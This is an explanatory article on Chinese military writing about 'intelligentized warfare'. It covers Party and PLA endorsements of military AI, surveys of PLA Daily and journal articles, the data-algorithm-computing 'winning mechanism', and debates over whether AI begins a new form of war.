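# Chinese military writing on intelligentized warfare and the safety of military AI

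## China's military, its publications and the term "intelligentization"

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, answers to the Chinese Communist Party. The party's leader, Xi Jinping, has pressed the PLA since 2017 to adopt artificial intelligence (AI) faster. The Chinese name for that effort is *junshi zhinenghua* (军事智能化), "military intelligentization". A narrower term, *zhinenghua zhanzheng* (智能化战争), refers to the kind of war the effort prepares for, in which AI and autonomous machines dominate. Translators render the narrower term as "intelligentized warfare" or "intelligent warfare". Chinese authors often use the two terms together without distinguishing them.

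Chinese officers, military academics and weapons engineers have published thousands of articles on intelligentized warfare, most of them only in Chinese. The PLA reveals little about its plans or equipment, so foreign analysts rely heavily on these articles.

### The armed forces and the people who write about them

The Party founded the PLA in 1927, and by 2017 the force had about two million personnel, according to China Daily's *Xi Jinping delivers report to CPC congress, stressing socialism* (2017). The Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, is its high command. Under it, theater commands run operations, while the services (the army, navy, air force and others) build the forces those commands use. In a July 2026 speech, Xi restated the political rule behind this arrangement, that "the barrel of the gun must always obey the party's command," and called for a harder fight against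 corruption in the ranks, according to Reuters's *China's Xi urges deeper anti-graft fight in military, Xinhua reports* (2026).

Much of the writing on AI comes from three military institutions. The Academy of Military Sciences is the PLA's highest research institute for military science. Bresnick (2024) notes in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* that the PLA directed the academy to combine new technologies with new ways of fighting as part of Xi's reforms. The National Defense University educates senior officers, and its Joint Operations College contributes essays on how to plan future wars. The National University of Defense Technology trains technical officers. Its staff write papers on algorithms and drones for engineering journals and essays on the future of war for the newspapers.

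Officers in ordinary units also write about AI. In *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) found recent newspaper articles by members of an air defense brigade and by a major general in a provincial military district.

The main outlet for the essays is PLA Daily, the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission. It usually prints four articles on military theory every Tuesday and Thursday, as Takagi (2025) explains in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, and national news agencies reprint many of them. The academic journals have a smaller and more specialized readership. The newspaper is the better source for what the PLA tells its own officers about AI, while the journals are better for what its engineers are working on.

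### Three stages of modernization

Chinese military theory divides modernization into stages of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021) summarizes this history as Chinese writers tell it. For much of the twentieth century, machines replaced human strength, and armies competed on the range and mobility of their vehicles, ships and aircraft and on the destructive power of their ammunition. In the 1990s, the emphasis began to shift to information. Networks joined separate weapons into a "system-of-systems", and the side that could collect information and deny it to the enemy had the advantage. In the third stage, AI takes over functions that people used to perform, whereas earlier information systems only assisted them.

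Wang and colleagues describe the PLA's own stages as a practical sequence. Mechanization means acquiring modern weapons that match those of other major militaries in number and quality. Informatization means collecting digital data from those weapons and connecting them. Intelligentization follows once the connected weapons produce more data than staffs can handle, and the PLA needs AI to manage the data, automate some of the weapons and speed up decisions. For example, giving a tank a better engine and gun is mechanization. Adding a data link that shows the tank's position on a shared map is informatization, and adding software that uses the map to propose which tank should fire is intelligentization.

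The stages overlap, and the PLA entered the third before it had finished the first. In 2019 the Chinese government wrote that the PLA "has yet to complete the task of mechanization" and urgently needed to improve its informatization. The Diplomat's *Innovation in the New Era of Chinese Military Power* (2019) singled out this passage as a frank admission. Sixteen months later the Ministry of National Defense announced that the PLA had "basically achieved mechanization" and made significant progress in informatization. This wording is almost identical to the target Xi had set in 2017 for 2020, so it is better evidence that the ministry wanted to declare the target met than that the PLA had fixed the shortcomings of 2019.

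English translations of these terms are inconsistent. Official translators often render informatization (信息化) as "IT application", and intelligentization appears as "smartification" in a translation of a civilian policy, the Central Committee General Office and State Council General Office's *Outline of the National Informatization Development Strategy* (2016). The outline treats smartification as one feature of informatization, alongside digitization and networking. Military theorists made it a separate stage, which raises the question of whether it also begins a new form of war.

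### The kill chain and the OODA loop

The kill chain (杀伤链) is one of two concepts that recur when Chinese authors explain what AI is for. It is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. Suppose a drone's radar picks up a ship. A person or a piece of software has to identify it as a destroyer rather than a ferry, track it, choose a weapon, guide the weapon in and check whether it hit. If one step fails, the strike usually fails. Wang and colleagues could sort much of the PLA's AI research by such steps (finding, classifying, tracking and targeting), together with work on predicting what an enemy's uncrewed system will do and on helping commanders decide.

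The OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) describes decision-making more generally than the kill chain, which follows one target from detection to damage. The American fighter pilot and strategist John Boyd developed the idea. Each side takes in the situation, makes sense of it, chooses and acts, and the action changes the situation for both. A side that completes the loop faster leaves its opponent responding to circumstances that no longer hold. A headquarters repeats the loop for every kind of decision. Chinese writers often use the American acronym, usually to argue that AI will shorten the loop.

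### What the Party and government have endorsed

Individual authors may write what they like about AI within the limits of censorship, but the military itself has committed to much less, and only in a few official texts.

Before 2017, the Party's top-level formula for the armed forces had only two parts. The report to the Party's 2012 congress, reproduced in China Daily's *18th CPC National Congress* (2012), set the armed forces the "dual historic tasks" of mechanization and "full IT application". Party congresses meet every five years, and the leader's report to each one sets the policy that officials and officers are to follow.

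Xi added the third element, intelligentization, in his report to the 19th Party Congress on October 18, 2017. In the part on the armed forces, he called on the military to 加快军事智能化发展, literally "accelerate the development of military intelligentization". The official English in Xinhua's bilingual edition, *党的十九大报告(双语全文)* (2017), has the clumsy phrase "speed up development of intelligent military", which a search for the usual English term would miss. Pollpeter and Kerrigan cite the speech as the starting point, as does Bresnick. Takagi is wrong to write that the concept "was not mentioned" at that congress, and Xi's order is five years older than Takagi's account implies.

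The order was only one item in a long sentence that also covers new combat forces, realistic training and joint operations. Xi set dates for other goals: mechanization basically achieved by 2020, the modernization of the armed forces basically complete by 2035, and "world-class forces" by the middle of the century. He set no date for intelligentization and did not explain it.

The State Council Information Office's *China's National Defense in the New Era* (2019), a white paper setting out the government's defense policy, states that war is moving faster toward its informatized form and that intelligentized warfare is "on the horizon". It names AI, quantum information, big data, cloud computing and the internet of things as the technologies behind the change. The Jamestown Foundation's *The Chinese Military Reforms and Transforms in the "New Era"* compares this with the previous white paper,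 from 2015, which described weapons as becoming "long-range precision, intelligent, stealthy and unmanned". Between the two papers, "intelligent" went from describing weapons to describing a kind of war. Analysts at NIDS, the Japanese defense ministry's research institute, read the 2019 wording as a hint that Beijing had become aware of a new form of war.

The 14th Five-Year Plan, the national program for 2021 to 2025, turned the idea from a description into an instruction. In it, the leadership told the military to "accelerate integrated development of mechanization, informatization, and intelligentization", as quoted by Bresnick. "Integrated" meant that the PLA was to pursue all three at once rather than complete one before starting the next, which suited a force that had recently admitted to gaps in the first two.

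*Hold High the Great Banner of Socialism with Chinese Characteristics* (Xi, 2022), the report to the 20th Party Congress, used the term intelligentization three times by Takagi's count and called for intelligent combat capabilities, among other things. The term had appeared in a single phrase in 2017, so the repetition marks a rise in priority. According to Wang and colleagues, Xi told military delegates to the national legislature in March 2025 to speed up the development of "new quality combat power", a slogan that one major general explained as research in emerging fields such as AI and big data.

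Xi made the latest statement on July 30, 2026, at a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership. Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026) reports that he called for more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and further work on the military's information network, in order to "gradually establish an intelligent military system". Varma (2026), in *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military*, gives nearly the same words as a direct quotation. Xi linked the session to the goals for the PLA's centenary in 2027, but the word "gradually" sets no deadline for the intelligent system. He also called for rigorous testing and evaluation under combat-oriented conditions and for the Party's "absolute leadership" over the armed forces.

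### Four surveys of the Chinese texts

Chinese authors publish more on military AI than any foreign analyst can read. Four individuals or teams have each read a defined sample, and together the samples cover October 2017 to July 2025 without a gap. Pollpeter and Kerrigan work at CNA, an American research organization that specializes in defense. Bresnick wrote for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Takagi is a colonel in Japan's army, the Ground Self-Defense Force. Wang and colleagues wrote for the RAND Corporation, another American research organization.

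| Survey | Sample | Period of publication | Where the texts appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollpeter and Kerrigan (CNA) | 52 articles | October 2017 to December 2020 | Six Party, state and military outlets; 69 percent in PLA Daily |
| Bresnick (CSET) | 130 journal articles, 59 of them read most closely | January 2020 to December 2022 | Journals in China's largest academic database |
| Takagi | About 370 articles on military theory, 132 of which refer to AI | January to December 2023 | PLA Daily only |
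| Wang and colleagues (RAND) | More than 100 articles and news items | January 2024 to July 2025 | 16 academic journals, PLA Daily, state television and other media |

The samples differ in kind as well as date, so reading them as a time series is risky. Pollpeter and Kerrigan searched for the terms "military intelligentization" and "intelligent warfare", so every author in their sample had already accepted the vocabulary. Over a quarter of the articles came from authors at the Academy of Military Sciences. Newspaper essayists rarely go into engineering, and Pollpeter and Kerrigan warn that some of the opinions may not match what the technology can do.

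Bresnick's 59 articles come from a different population. Affiliates of the PLA and its academies wrote 20 of them, people in the defense industry 16, academics at civilian universities 12, and people with other or unknown affiliations 11. Because Bresnick chose articles that discuss obstacles to military AI, they are good evidence of what worries Chinese specialists but poor evidence of how worried the average specialist is. The share that raised obstacles at all, 59 out of 130 (45 percent), is still informative. If the journal authors of 2022 sound more doubtful than the newspaper essayists of 2019, the type of publication may explain the difference, rather than a change of mind.

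Takagi sampled every article on military theory that one newspaper printed in one year, and a little over a third concerned AI. The sample is narrow, but it is the only one of the four that shows what share of the PLA's published theory is about AI.

The RAND sample leans toward engineering journals such as *Acta Armamentarii* and *Tactical Missile Technology*. Wang and colleagues built their list by following leads from one journal to the next, and often had only an abstract. They could not tell which papers mattered because the papers were too new for citation counts to mean much. An author who writes about missile guidance has little reason to discuss how wars start, so the absence of that subject from an engineering journal is less informative than its absence from the theory pages of PLA Daily would be.

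All four surveys rely on texts that someone in authority allowed to be published. More than three-quarters of Bresnick's 59 articles appeared in publications managed by the PLA, the defense industry or other government bodies. Publication by such a body does not make an article policy. Pollpeter and Kerrigan found authors in the same official outlets disagreeing about whether machines would eventually replace soldiers altogether, which would be unlikely if every article stated a settled position. An article in PLA Daily does show that its argument is acceptable, and an argument that many authors repeat over several years is probably one that officers are meant to absorb.

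Censorship and caution mostly lead Chinese publications to understate the PLA's weaknesses. An author who openly criticizes the PLA may suffer professionally, and censors can remove whole publications. Bresnick adjusted for this by counting recommendations as signs of weakness. If an author urges China to develop better sensors, for example, the present sensors are presumably not good enough. This inference is reasonable but can exaggerate weaknesses, because engineers everywhere end their papers by recommending more work on their own subject. Explicit complaints are stronger evidence, because an author takes a risk by publishing one and is usually writing for Chinese colleagues who would notice if it were made up. Newspaper articles deserve more suspicion than journal articles because, as Wang and colleagues point out, newspaper editors have propaganda to deliver and may leave out weaknesses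 that embarrass the Party.

Secrecy is a more serious limit on what these publications can show. Many of the authors have no access to classified programs, and those who do are not allowed to write about them. Bresnick therefore does not claim that the authors influence the PLA or that their view of its equipment is accurate. Extensive writing about a use of AI also does not mean that troops have that capability. Wang and colleagues found reports from several regions of units using AI to manage supplies, but only conceptual discussion in PLA publications of using it to speed up the OODA loop or coordinate groups of machines in combat. Their sample ended a year before Xi asked for an "intelligent military system", so none of the surveys can show how military authors have used that phrase.

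Bresnick observed in 2024 that the PLA had released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare and judged the definitions of the term to be "purposefully vague". Most of the articles that Pollpeter and Kerrigan read never define it directly. Xi's speeches oblige every officer to favor intelligentization but don't specify what it consists of, so each author has to work that out.

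## What Chinese writers mean by intelligentized warfare

Chinese writers have no agreed definition of intelligentized warfare, but most describe it in similar terms. They expect AI to turn large amounts of data into predictions and plans, and the side that does this faster and better to win. Chinese theorists call this kind of causal explanation a "winning mechanism" (制胜机理).

### Definitions and the broader term

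Huang Heqing, Xu Jinhua and Yuan Yi published one of the few explicit definitions in November 2019 in China Defense News, a military newspaper. In Pollpeter and Kerrigan's translation, they wrote of "the extensive use of AI in various fields of military construction" to "enhance, extend, and replace human intelligence".

"Military construction" is a literal translation of a Chinese phrase for building up the armed forces, so this definition does not mention fighting. This is probably because the article compared mechanization, informatization and intelligentization as stages of modernization. Pollpeter and Kerrigan quote the definition as one of intelligent warfare, but it fits military intelligentization better.

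Chinese writers use "military intelligentization" for every military use of AI, and "intelligentized warfare" usually only for its use in war. Software that predicts which spare parts a supply depot will run out of is an example of intelligentization. A group of drones that divides up targets among its members during an attack is an example of both. Judging by the evidence that Wang and colleagues collected, the PLA has begun to intelligentize, for instance in its supply work, but has not shown that it can fight an intelligentized war.

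Even the broader term has no fixed limits. Takagi explains intelligentization as the use of weapons systems based on AI, which would leave out the depot. Joel Wuthnow, a China specialist at the American National Defense University, uses the term more broadly in China Brief's *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook* (2021), including nanotechnology, biotechnology and hypersonic weapons. A hypersonic missile with no AI on board could therefore count for Wuthnow but not for Takagi. The PLA's newspaper also uses the term broadly. *Intelligent Technology Empowers the Conversion and Use of Military Theory*, a PLA Daily article of November 17, 2026, opens by claiming that intelligent technology is entering every field of defense and military development, and then applies this claim to military theory itself.

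Pollpeter and Kerrigan found more agreement on what intelligentized warfare looks like than on how to define it. Three features recur in their sample:

- AI and autonomous systems are the main thing that separates it from informatized warfare.
- Human and machine intelligence work in combination, with AI taking over some tasks that people used to do.
- AI enters every military function, including command, weapons, training, logistics and intelligence.

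Defining intelligentized warfare by its reliance on AI is close to circular, because the definition does not specify how much AI a war must involve. In *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (2022), Iida Masafumi, a researcher at NIDS, found the same uncertainty in the PLA's debate. Iida writes that Chinese authors argue the change from informatized warfare could be revolutionary, depending on how far AI develops. The requirement that AI enter every function is more demanding, because a force that bought autonomous drones but planned and supplied its operations as before would not meet it.

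Combining human and machine intelligence raises the question of which tasks each should do. In *Understanding the Change in Ways of Cognition in Intelligentized Warfare* (PLA Daily, November 24, 2026), Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng propose that people make the qualitative judgments and machines do the quantitative work. Software would find links between radio signals, network traffic and other data. It could, for instance, identify the habits of an enemy headquarters from its communications. Commanders would concentrate on strategy, weighing values and creative thinking.

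### The winning mechanism, step by step

Chinese theorists give each form of war its own winning mechanism. The Japanese original of Iida's study (2020) cites a 2013 textbook from the Academy of Military Sciences that explained mechanized war as the use of matter and energy to destroy an enemy's people and equipment. Theorists usually explain intelligentized war in terms of data, algorithms and computing power.

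Li Dapeng gave the shortest version in China Youth Daily in 2019, equating data with resources, algorithms with intelligence and computing power with speed. Li also called the three the "key" to the winning mechanism. Pollpeter and Kerrigan attribute these remarks to two different writers, but their footnotes cite two articles by Li. They count 31 of their 52 articles as discussing at least one of the three, so the vocabulary is common. However, that count would include an article that mentions only data, and they do not report how many authors set out the whole argument.

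Suppose, for example, that an enemy air defense battery keeps its radar off for most of the day and moves every night. The attacker wants to destroy it before it can fire.

The attacker starts with months of recorded radar signals, drone video and satellite images. Chinese writers have called data the "new oil" and the most important resource in this kind of war. *Grasp the Features of the Operational System's Intelligentized Evolution* (Sheng Fei, Liang Haimin and Song Zhifeng, 2026), a PLA Daily article of November 12, describes data as "raw material" for AI models once people or software have labeled, cleaned and merged it. Writers at the Academy of Military Sciences had made a similar point in a weekly PLA Daily series in the fall of 2019. They wanted the PLA to centralize its databases and use common formats and open standards. Drone video is of little use to an algorithm if only the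 drone unit's own software can open it.

Algorithms turn the data into a prediction. In the example, a model learns that the battery stays close to paved roads, prefers tree cover and tends to move just after a satellite has passed. It then estimates a 60 percent chance that the battery is in a certain wood, 25 percent that it is in a quarry and 15 percent that it is elsewhere. Other software uses those figures to produce plans, such as sending most of the drones to the wood and a few to the quarry.

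Zhang Guangshan and Meng want commanders to get used to answers given as probabilities. They say commanders used to predict the enemy's plan and choose the best response, but in a fast war with many more variables, the best response may change before anyone finds it. They recommend having software list the possible plans with the odds and drawbacks of each. The commander would then pick one that is good enough in the time available. They would also send forces where the probabilities indicate the greatest threat, instead of where a single forecast puts the enemy.

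Computing power determines whether a prediction arrives in time to be used. If the battery will move again at nightfall, even an accurate prediction is useless if it arrives at midnight. Chai Shan argued in PLA Daily in 2019 that nobody can fight an intelligentized war without strong computing power, however good the data and algorithms. Several writers at the time expected quantum, photonic or biological computers to supply it. Sheng and colleagues also mention edge computing, in which a machine near the sensor processes the data instead of sending it to a distant center.

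The side that is ahead in all three should find the battery first and strike first. Some writers go further and expect an advantage in algorithms to allow "winning without fighting", a phrase from the ancient strategist Sun Tzu. This last claim has the least support. A side that finds the battery may still lack a missile that can reach it, and the enemy government may not give in after the battery is destroyed. The argument is about how one side might decide faster, and it assumes that side has enough weapons and a political aim they can achieve.

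Chai also wrote that more complete data, stronger computing and more advanced algorithms each raise the probability of victory. Their effects more plausibly multiply than add, although Chai's wording suggests addition, because an army with no computing power probably could not fight this way at all. This fits Zhang Xicheng's (2026) warning in *Striving to Be First on the Intelligentization Track*, a PLA Daily commentary of November 25, that even very advanced equipment is only a "technological ornament" if its data do not connect with other systems or the PLA lacks people with the right skills.

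### A contest of algorithms

Some Chinese writers describe future war as a contest between algorithms. According to Howard Wang and John Dotson (2019), in *The "Algorithm Game" and Its Implications for Chinese War Control*, Li Minghai, a senior colonel who taught at China's National Defense University, introduced the term "algorithm game" (算法博弈) in two articles in early 2019. The Chinese word for "game" in this term comes from game theory, where each player's best move depends on what the other does. Eastwood (2019), in *A Smarter Battlefield?*, writes that PLA theorists hoped such ideas would help their commanders understand events better than the enemy did and reduce the "fog of war", the uncertainty commanders face when making decisions.

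The reasoning behind the phrase is simple. Two modern armed forces may have similar sensors and missiles, and both will collect more data than their staffs can read. The remaining difference is how well their software makes sense of it. Ben Noon and Chris Bassler report, in CSBA's *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, that Chinese theorists also use the phrase "algorithmic warfare", and point out its resemblance to the language of Robert Work, a former US deputy defense secretary. (CSBA, the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, is an American research organization.)

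Li taught at a military university, and the essay put forward a theory that the PLA had not adopted as a plan. Foreign readers have sometimes overstated its official status. The Washington Times (2019), for example, introduced it as an outline of how the PLA "plans to deploy" AI.

The theory is harder to apply to an enemy whose models are just as good. Noon and Bassler consider it a real possibility that American and Chinese efforts will end in parity, with neither side gaining a decisive advantage despite large investments. Similar models could even be a handicap. If two headquarters run similar software on similar data, each can estimate what the other's software will recommend, so a commander who always follows the recommendation becomes easy to predict.

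Sheng and colleagues offer an answer to the problem of parity, without naming it. They argue that under intelligentized conditions no advantage fixed before a war will last. Instead, the advantage depends on how quickly each side improves its systems while fighting, by collecting new data, updating its algorithms and testing the changes in simulation. They write that the strong side grows stronger and the weak side weaker as the war goes on.

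This argument is stronger than the claim that the side with the better algorithm wins, because it allows for an enemy who adapts. But if both sides learn at the same speed, neither has an advantage. Sheng and colleagues also give no reason why a lead in learning must grow. Data about an enemy lose value when the enemy changes its behavior, and the losing side has the stronger motive to change. In the example, a battery may stop using roads after drones destroy the batteries near it, and months of data on road movements would then mislead the attacker.

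Noon and Bassler also found the view in the Chinese texts that the advantage goes to the side that better combines human creativity with machine calculation. They themselves expect organization to matter if the technology is equal. They think the United States might gain an advantage from "mission command", the practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them decide how.

False data are a more serious problem. If the crew of the air defense battery leaves a decoy transmitter in the quarry every night for three weeks, the attacker's model may put the chance of finding the battery there at 80 percent. A better algorithm of the same kind may learn the false pattern sooner, and a faster computer will produce the wrong answer sooner. Chai's rule that more of each ingredient raises the chance of victory therefore holds only while the data are mostly true.

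Chinese authors know this, though not all include it in the theory. Lei Shuai and Lu Bin of the Academy of Military Sciences called in 2019 for ways to check that military data were authentic and timely. Sheng and colleagues warn that an enemy could "poison" a model's training data or mislead the software that interprets sensor data. The winning mechanism also depends on connecting everything, and those connections would let errors spread. Sheng and colleagues add that the failure of one node could spread through the system's automated decisions until the whole system collapses.

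Zhang Guangshan and Meng are more confident. They expect algorithms to judge the reliability of incoming information, discard what is irrelevant and correct their own conclusions when new facts contradict them. This would deal with accidental errors and clutter, but Zhang Guangshan and Meng do not discuss an enemy who makes false reports look reliable. An enemy who can fake the original data may also be able to fake the corrections.

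### The 2020 Science of Military Strategy

The *Science of Military Strategy* (战略学) carries more weight than newspaper essays, which give individual authors' views, because China's National Defense University uses it to teach senior officers how to plan and conduct wars. The university issued a revised edition in August 2020. Wuthnow, who compared it with the 2017 edition, describes it as doctrinal teaching material and not doctrine "per se". A team under a deputy commandant of the university coordinated the chapters, and Wuthnow thinks the authors probably had access to the PLA's unpublished strategy. The book is therefore a good guide to what the university wanted senior officers to learn, but it is not a set of orders.

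In their postscript, the editors cite intelligentization as one of their reasons for revising the book. They say the new edition had to adapt to a "major trend" in which the form of war was shifting from informatization to intelligentization. The body of the book is more cautious, and treats intelligentization as a growing feature of the existing kind of war, not yet as a replacement for it. A new section in the chapter on war planning still calls current wars "informationized local wars" ("informationized" is another translation of "informatized") and says their "intelligentized features" are "becoming steadily more apparent".

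The additions are brief and scattered. Most of the chapters on the individual services now list intelligentization among the capabilities to develop. The navy chapter, for example, calls for research on "intelligentized equipment" where the 2017 text dealt with mechanized and informatized systems. The only completely new chapter is about joint logistics. The authors also updated the "basic operational form", the PLA's label for the dominant features of modern fighting. It is now "multi-domain integrated joint operations", meaning close coordination across land, sea, air, space, cyberspace and other domains. The new label does not mention AI, although AI might help with that coordination.

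Wuthnow's conclusion that the edition is "not a fundamental rethinking" of Chinese strategy is better supported than Mayer's (2025) view of the same book. In *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, Mayer reads it as a "decisive doctrinal turn" that makes intelligentized warfare the "dominant paradigm" of future conflict. The postscript gives this reading some support, but the chapters that Wuthnow cites page by page do not, and Mayer refers to the book only in general terms.

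### PLA Daily in late 2026

The PLA Daily articles from October and November 2026 keep the three ingredients and much of the old imagery. Data were once called the "new oil". Zhang Xicheng now calls them "new-type ammunition", and describes algorithms as the key to victory and communications links as the lifeline of the battlefield. But while Li Dapeng and Chai wrote mainly about what a force needs to possess, the 2026 articles focus more on how a force learns, copes with uncertainty and fits the parts together.

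Zhang Guangshan and Meng conclude that the advantage now belongs to the side whose system for understanding the war is more advanced and adaptable, rather than the side with the most experience. They mention that commanders could use large AI models to compare a situation with past wars and exercises. They also expect commanders to give the machine their first intuition and sometimes get back a plan that contradicts it or that they had never considered.

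Sheng and colleagues describe how AI might change a whole fighting force in stages. At first, the PLA would add AI to existing tasks without altering its structure. Once AI was in wide enough use, the old structure would limit its usefulness, and the force would reorganize with fewer layers of command and some decisions made autonomously. Eventually the system would learn and adapt by itself, though the authors insist that this does not simply mean removing people. Their article appeared less than four months after Xi called for an "intelligent military system" and is one of the fuller descriptions of what such a system could be. They do not cite his speech or say which stage the PLA has reached.

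Zhang Xicheng's complaints suggest that parts of the Chinese military are still near the beginning of the shift to intelligentized warfare. Zhang writes that some units have received new equipment, but their commanders still plan from old experience and apply the thinking of mechanized war to intelligent platforms. Zhang also argues that technology will not become combat power if it stays in laboratories and exhibition halls, and wants human-machine teamwork and AI-assisted analysis built into realistic training. These admissions are useful evidence because Zhang was writing to encourage the troops and had no obvious reason to invent them.

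They also fit poorly with another recent article. *Grasping the Timing and Momentum of Military Intelligentization*, which PLA Daily published on October 24, opens with Friedrich Engels's remark that new military technology forces changes in the way armies fight, often against the will of their commanders. In Zhang's account, commanders have the technology but have so far resisted the change.

The 2026 essays are no better than the earlier ones as evidence of what equipment exists. Zhang Guangshan and Meng write in the present tense that algorithms can analyze data from the whole battlefield in seconds or even milliseconds, but they name no system, unit or test that has done so.

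## What changes in war and what stays the same

Chinese military theorists divide the history of war into stages, which they call forms of war (战争形态). They mostly agree on the stages up to the present but disagree about whether AI is starting another. This disagreement matters because the PLA bases its strategy on an official judgment about which form of war prevails. Most theorists also believe that some features of war, including its political purpose, stay the same in every stage.

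### The sequence of forms

In *Focusing on the Main Content of War Design* (PLA Daily, June 20, 2019), Wang Ke, Bai Guangwei and Yuan Yi define a form of war as a stage in the history of war, distinguished mainly by the technology of its principal weapons. They count four forms so far, and intelligentized war would be the fifth.

The table below combines descriptions by Iida and by Yang Yaohui, who wrote on the same newspaper page. It also includes descriptions from *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare* (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025), which compares Chinese and Russian writing on AI and war.

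| Form of war | Principal weapons | How forces work together |
|---|---|---|
| Cold weapons | Swords and spears | Troops fight in close formations and follow beacons, drums and flags |
| Firearms ("hot weapons") | Guns and artillery | Orders from a command post concentrate fire on one place |
| Mechanized | Tanks, aircraft, warships | Groups of machines compete in firepower and mobility |
| Informatized | Guided weapons, sensors, networks | A network links sensors to weapons, and each side seeks better information |
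| Intelligentized | AI and autonomous systems | People and machines decide together, and each side seeks "intelligence supremacy" (制智权) |

"Intelligence" in the last row means the ability to understand and decide. It does not refer to spying.

The sequence of forms of war varies by author. Li Minghai, the senior colonel who introduced the "algorithm game", derives each form from how a society produces goods. Iida reports that Li puts firearms in the same mechanized form as tanks and aircraft because all are industrial products. By that count, intelligentized war is the fourth form. Hsieh Yu-lin (2020), writing for Taiwanese officers in *The PLA's Understanding of Intelligentized Warfare and Its Lessons*, presents it as the fifth and writes as if the PLA had already agreed on this, which it had not.

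Nuclear weapons have no stage of their own in either version. Soviet theorists worked from the same Marxist assumptions but, according to Puranen and Kukkola, counted three modern revolutions in warfare: mechanization, nuclear weapons and information technology. The stages are therefore partly a theorist's choice, although Chinese authors usually describe them as objective facts.

Puranen and Kukkola explain that the leaders of the Party and the PLA define the main attributes of the prevailing form of war. This definition and a "primary strategic direction", the region where war is most likely, form the basis of the "military strategic guidelines", the PLA's highest-level strategy. Under the current guidelines, the form of war is informatized warfare and the primary direction is Taiwan and the South China Sea. Puranen and Kukkola take this from work that Joel Wuthnow and Taylor Fravel published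 in 2023, so they could have missed a later change. Unless the guidelines have changed, an officer who writes that intelligentized war has already arrived is describing a form of war that the official strategy has not yet adopted.

### A three-part test for a new form of war

Wang Ke and colleagues write about "war design", the attempt to work out in advance what a future war will be like and build forces for it. In their account, planners first identify the form of war because the later steps depend on it. They then predict which wars may happen, study the winning mechanism, develop a concept for fighting and derive the forces they need.

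They propose that three elements distinguish one form of war from another:

- the technology of weapons and equipment
- the organization of forces
- the way those forces fight

A new form of war exists once all three have changed in kind, one after another. Wang Ke and colleagues require all three changes, but they call the change in weapons decisive and treat the other two as its consequences.

The tank shows how the test works. Britain first sent tanks into battle in 1916, which changed the weapons. Germany formed its first armored divisions in 1935, grouping tanks with infantry, artillery and engineers who could keep up with them. In 1940 those divisions broke through the French line and drove to the English Channel. France had more tanks than Germany but had spread many of them among its infantry units. By this test, tanks alone did not bring about mechanized war, and the changes in organization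 and ways of fighting took another 24 years.

*Military Rules Come Before Algorithms*, a PLA Daily article (October 1, 2026), supports this reading. It opens with the argument that muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons changed war through organization, tactics and command, not through technology alone.

The test gives a mixed result for late 2026. Weapons have changed the most. Software can identify targets, steer drones and propose plans, and Zhang Xicheng writes that recent conflicts have given a first view of its power. However, most of the aircraft, ships and missiles now in service would still work without AI. Puranen and Kukkola judged in late 2025 that AI was so far "mostly an emerging and imaginary element" in the war in Ukraine. Their judgment is a single assessment of one war, and AI has advanced quickly since then, but it suggests that the change in weapons is incomplete.

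The organization of forces has changed less. Zhang Guangshan and Meng describe a network of soldiers, drones, reconnaissance platforms and command posts that can each observe and judge independently. If an attack destroyed a headquarters, the rest would share information and keep fighting. Such an army would be fundamentally different from one that passes reports up to a commander and orders down. Zhang Guangshan and Meng do not name an army that has reorganized this way, and Sheng Fei and coauthors place reorganization at a later stage of AI adoption.

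In China, at any rate, the way forces fight has changed least. Zhang Xicheng criticizes units for using new equipment in old ways. These units meet the first part of the test, which concerns equipment, but not the third, which concerns how forces fight.

Wang Ke and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2019. They wrote that several generations of warfare coexisted, that war as a whole was moving toward the advanced stage of informatized war, and that its intelligentized features were becoming more obvious.

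The test does not specify how large a change must be to count as a change in kind. Because its proponents consider the weapons decisive, a reader could argue that AI has already made the new form inevitable and that there is no need to wait for the other two changes. The test also applies to war in general, so a new form could arrive through foreign armies while the PLA is still catching up. Hu Jian, whose article on military theory appeared on the same page, wrote that the PLA had never fought a typical mechanized war and that its organization and command were still moving from mechanization to informatization.

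### A break with the past or a later stage

Li Shijiang and two coauthors at the National Defense University's Joint Operations College are among those who expect AI to change the form of war. In Iida's summary of their 2018 article, advances in science produce new weapons, which change formations, methods and theories, and eventually the form of war. Gunpowder made the old infantry and cavalry obsolete, and the steam engine led to mechanized war. Li Minghai argues from economics that war must also change once AI replaces the brain in calculation and becomes the main means of production.

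Both arguments assume that AI, like gunpowder and steam, starts a new stage of warfare. Past revolutions can't show whether it does, because plenty of military inventions, such as radar and the helicopter, were important without starting a new stage in anyone's list.

Other Chinese authors see AI as the advanced stage of informatized war. Wang Li, who worked at a state-owned defense electronics group, argued in 2017 that intelligentization continues and develops informatization. Ren Zehua and Jing Bing of the Army Infantry College wrote a year later that intelligentized war had once been a subcategory of informatized war, alongside "digital warfare" and "networked warfare". Digital warfare focuses on controlling individual circuits, networked warfare on whole networks, and intelligentized warfare on cooperation between people and machines.

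Ren and Jing call intelligentized warfare "the highest form of informatized warfare", but add that it has "sublated" informatized warfare. Marxists took the word "sublate" from Hegel, and it means to overcome something while preserving part of it. This wording lets Ren and Jing agree both with writers who see intelligentized warfare as a stage of informatized warfare and with those who see it as a new form of war.

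For Li Dapeng of the Naval University of Engineering, how to classify a war fought with AI depends on how far AI develops. Li regards such a war as still informatized war, at a higher level, because AI is a kind of information technology. But if AI develops far enough, Li thinks it could bring a change as great as mechanization or nuclear weapons. Iida considers this view the "largest common denominator" of the PLA's debate.

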